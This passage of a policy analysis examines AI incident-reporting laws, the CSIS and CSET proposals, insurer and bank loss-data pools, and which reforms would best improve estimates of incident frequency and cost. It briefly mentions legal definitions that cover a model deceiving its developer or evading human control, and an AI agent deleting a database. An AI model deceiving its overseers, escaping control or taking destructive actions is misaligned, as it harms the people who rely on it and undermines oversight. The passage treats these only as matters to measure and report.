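The state laws have a much narrower purpose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

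A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

None of the six losses with known sums in the earlier list would clearly qualify. The Air Canada award and the frauds are far too small. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is large enough, but copying books isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. The $6.3 billion Binance theft is also large enough, but according to public accounts, people planned and directed it, so it probably wouldn't count as an attack without meaningful human oversight. A database of every report these laws require could therefore be empty in a year of very costly AI incidents.

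The reports also omit most of the fields an estimate needs. The state forms cover the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The laws don't require a dollar amount, a model version or a measure of use. New York's regulator may be able to ask for more, because the law gives it power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

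A 72-hour reporting deadline suits emergencies, when authorities need to respond before anyone knows the full extent of the harm, but it is too short for estimating losses. Developers may send an amended report later, but the three laws don't require them to.

The public will see little of what developers submit. CalMatters (2025) reports that Californians can't obtain the incident reports through public records requests, and that even the copies for legislators may have redactions to protect trade secrets. New York and Illinois also exempt the reports from public disclosure. The yearly summaries could show that certain kinds of incident have happened, but a total from a handful of developers would provide almost no information about firms that use their models.

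### What voluntary aviation reports can and can't show

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a broader system in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The paper recommends a two-track database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Firms would report routine incidents voluntarily, in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

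The model for the voluntary track is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses that no regulator would otherwise see. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report an event get limited protection from penalties.

Voluntary reports can establish that a problem happens, but not how common it is. NASA tells users that its voluntary aviation reports aren't a random sample and that people differ in how willing they are to submit them. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, for example, and says these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. CSIS argues that actuaries can begin to estimate base rates once AI reports accumulate by sector and use, but NASA's guidance implies that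 accumulating voluntary reports wouldn't be enough.

The same problem would affect AI reports, even with perfect usage data. If hospitals send 200 reports and banks send 50, hospitals may have more incidents, or their staff may have heard more about the database. Stronger legal protection for people who report incidents would also raise the number of reports, even if the number of incidents stayed the same. An actuary who used the yearly totals to measure risk would then wrongly conclude that AI had become more dangerous.

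Voluntary reports are useful for explaining why incidents happen. In aviation, an investigator can learn a great deal about why pilots misread an instruction from 30 detailed accounts, whether they describe most of the cases or one in a hundred. The blueprint cites evidence that voluntary reporting systems have improved safety, which is a good reason to build one for AI, but this doesn't show that they improve estimates of how often incidents occur.

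The compulsory track could be used to estimate an incident rate only if the law also required exposure data and reports of zero incidents. CSIS cites Illinois's law as evidence that Congress "would not be designing from scratch". That law offers a model for deadlines and confidentiality, but its threshold would exclude almost all the hospital incidents that CSIS wants to capture.

### Combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports

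*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes three channels for reporting AI incidents under one set of federal standards. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists could submit cases. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

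Their main cautionary example is US healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They argue that no single channel is enough, and that separate rules for each state or industry would repeat the problem.

Collecting reports through several channels would also allow a better estimate of how many incidents go unrecorded. Capture-recapture, which estimates missing events from the overlap between lists, needs at least one list that doesn't depend on the press. Compulsory company reports would provide one. If the public reported 100 incidents in a defined group of companies and only 60 appeared in the companies' own reports, regulators would have reason to think the companies were missing or withholding about 40% of such cases. The true share could be higher, because incidents that the public notices may also be easier for companies to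 notice.

This calculation requires someone to match reports of the same event, which conflicts with the anonymity that CSIS wants to offer. Without names, places and exact dates, two reports of one failure look like two failures. A trusted body could match the reports first, give each event a number, and then remove the identifying details.

### What happened when insurers and banks pooled data

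The July 2026 blueprint, whose lead author works for the AI insurer AIUC, recommends that insurers share a database combining public reports with policyholders' claims and near misses. Claims can record costs that the press never reports, and policy records show which insured firms had no claim. The database would therefore contain part of the denominator that news databases lack for calculating incident rates.

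Insurers have often refused to share such data because they hoped to price a new risk better than their competitors. The blueprint says this held back cyber insurance for some time. It argues that the advantage will be smaller for AI because each insurer's data will quickly go out of date. That is plausible, but pooled data will go out of date just as quickly, so a pool helps only if members submit claims promptly and record which version of a system was involved.

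In 2021, seven large cyber insurers, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView to combine data and improve the industry's response to cyber risk. The blueprint presents it as a precedent, but there is little evidence that estimates have improved. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2026) reports that data is still inconsistent across the industry and that there is no commonly adopted way to classify it. Insurers record different things, so someone has to standardise the data before comparing it over time.

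The American Academy of Actuaries explains that a new type of policy needs new fields in an insurer's claims system, such as the method of attack or the assets affected, but many insurers use old systems that are expensive to change. These insurers may therefore never record the information. Deciding on AI fields before many claims arrive would avoid some of this cost.

In 2002, a group of large banks founded the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX) to pool data on losses from fraud, system failures and other operational problems. Members submit individual losses of €20,000 or more, sorted by cause and line of business, and receive anonymised data from the other members. These records are much better than those in any AI database because they use common definitions, have a stated threshold and give losses as sums of money.

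The pool gave each bank evidence about large losses it had never suffered itself, but did not settle how much capital the bank should hold against them. International rules had allowed banks to use their own models, based partly on outside loss data, to estimate the size of loss that would be exceeded only once in a thousand years. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets those rules, abandoned this approach because the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare. The committee replaced it with a standard formula that relies mainly on a bank's size and its own past losses.

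Pooling data on AI losses could produce much more reliable estimates than the banks got if the task were more modest, such as estimating the frequency of a defined event or the mean of capped losses. The banks' models had to estimate an extreme loss from a heavy tail, which can't be done reliably even with thousands of records.

The blueprint's most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists studied pooled malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong. The blueprint credits the resulting advice with helping to reduce deaths sharply. As with the aviation reports, the benefit came from understanding causes. The claims don't include operations that went well, so researchers can't calculate the risk per operation from them.

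### Confidentiality, legal risk and cost

Firms have good reasons to resist sharing incident data. Logs can contain customers' personal information or trade secrets, and a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The blueprint mentions evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. According to the blueprint, voluntary schemes are unlikely ever to persuade developers to disclose near misses that could hurt their reputation.

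CSIS proposes to protect compulsory reports from public records requests and from use in court. This would probably increase reporting, but it could make it harder for victims to prove their case. A narrower rule would protect the report itself but leave the logs and other original evidence available to a court. Firms would then gain less by using a report to hide an incident, and victims would lose little.

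According to CSIS, security gives less reason to keep AI incident data confidential than it does for cyber insurance data. A report that an AI system invented a medical code gives an attacker nothing to use, and the same is true of many other errors. But a detailed description of a flaw like EchoLeak could help someone repeat the attack. The people running a database could withhold those details until the developer had fixed the flaw.

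Estimating how often incidents happen doesn't require most of the sensitive material. An analyst needs to know, for example, which version of an agent deleted a database, when it happened and what losses resulted. The full logs could stay with the firm unless an investigator asked for them.

The reporting burden of a basic system would be modest. If 3,100 firms each spent an hour a quarter on a short form, the total would be 12,400 hours a year, less than the 19,208 hours that US vehicle crash reporting takes. Investigations and changes to insurers' software would add to the burden. Reviewers of the blueprint warn that detailed rules for every industry could overburden firms that only use AI, and suggest that a general AI database should focus on types of failure common to many industries.

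### Which reforms would remove the most error

The reforms ranked first below are the ones most needed to estimate frequency, and better analysis of existing records cannot replace them.

| Rank | Reform | Error it removes | Evidence that the error is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usage figures from AI suppliers | Unknown exposure | AIID records of harmful chatbot responses rose sixfold while the estimated rate fell by almost half |
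| 2 | Compulsory reports, including zeros, from a defined group of firms | Unknown reporting probability | Only about 5% of consumer fraud victims complained to an official body or Better Business Bureau |
| 3 | Full costs of large losses, with later updates | Missing or understated extreme losses | One theft made up 80% of six known AI losses |
| 4 | Supplier and version in every record | Hidden dependence between losses | A correlation of 0.01 reduces 10,000 firms to the equivalent of 99 |
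| 5 | Common definitions and event numbers | Double counting and inconsistent totals | 77 AIM matches became three individual cases |
| 6 | Voluntary reports of near misses | Little error in frequency or cost, but gaps in knowledge of causes | NASA warns against inferring prevalence from such reports |

Usage figures are the first priority partly because few companies would have to provide them. The blueprint estimates that three suppliers of foundation models account for more than 80% of deployments. Regulators could ask them for quarterly totals of conversations or agent sessions, by broad type of use, without seeing any customer's data. These totals would be crude, but they would improve every rate that analysts now calculate from guesses about usage.

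Compulsory reports cost more than voluntary ones, but they need not cover every firm. A regulator could begin with one event in one industry, such as AI agents deleting patient records in hospitals, and require every hospital in a random sample to report how often it occurred. That would give a usable estimate of frequency sooner than a national database that accepted voluntary reports of every kind of incident.

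Analysts can already correct much of the double counting by reading the records, but they can't find unreported incidents that way. Double counting therefore ranks fifth, even though it can inflate a total many times over.

The order would change for other purposes. Someone estimating the total yearly cost should put the full costs of large losses first, since a perfect count of small incidents would barely change the total. An insurer worried about a shared failure would want data on suppliers and versions first. An engineer trying to prevent the next incident might learn most from the near misses at the bottom of the table.
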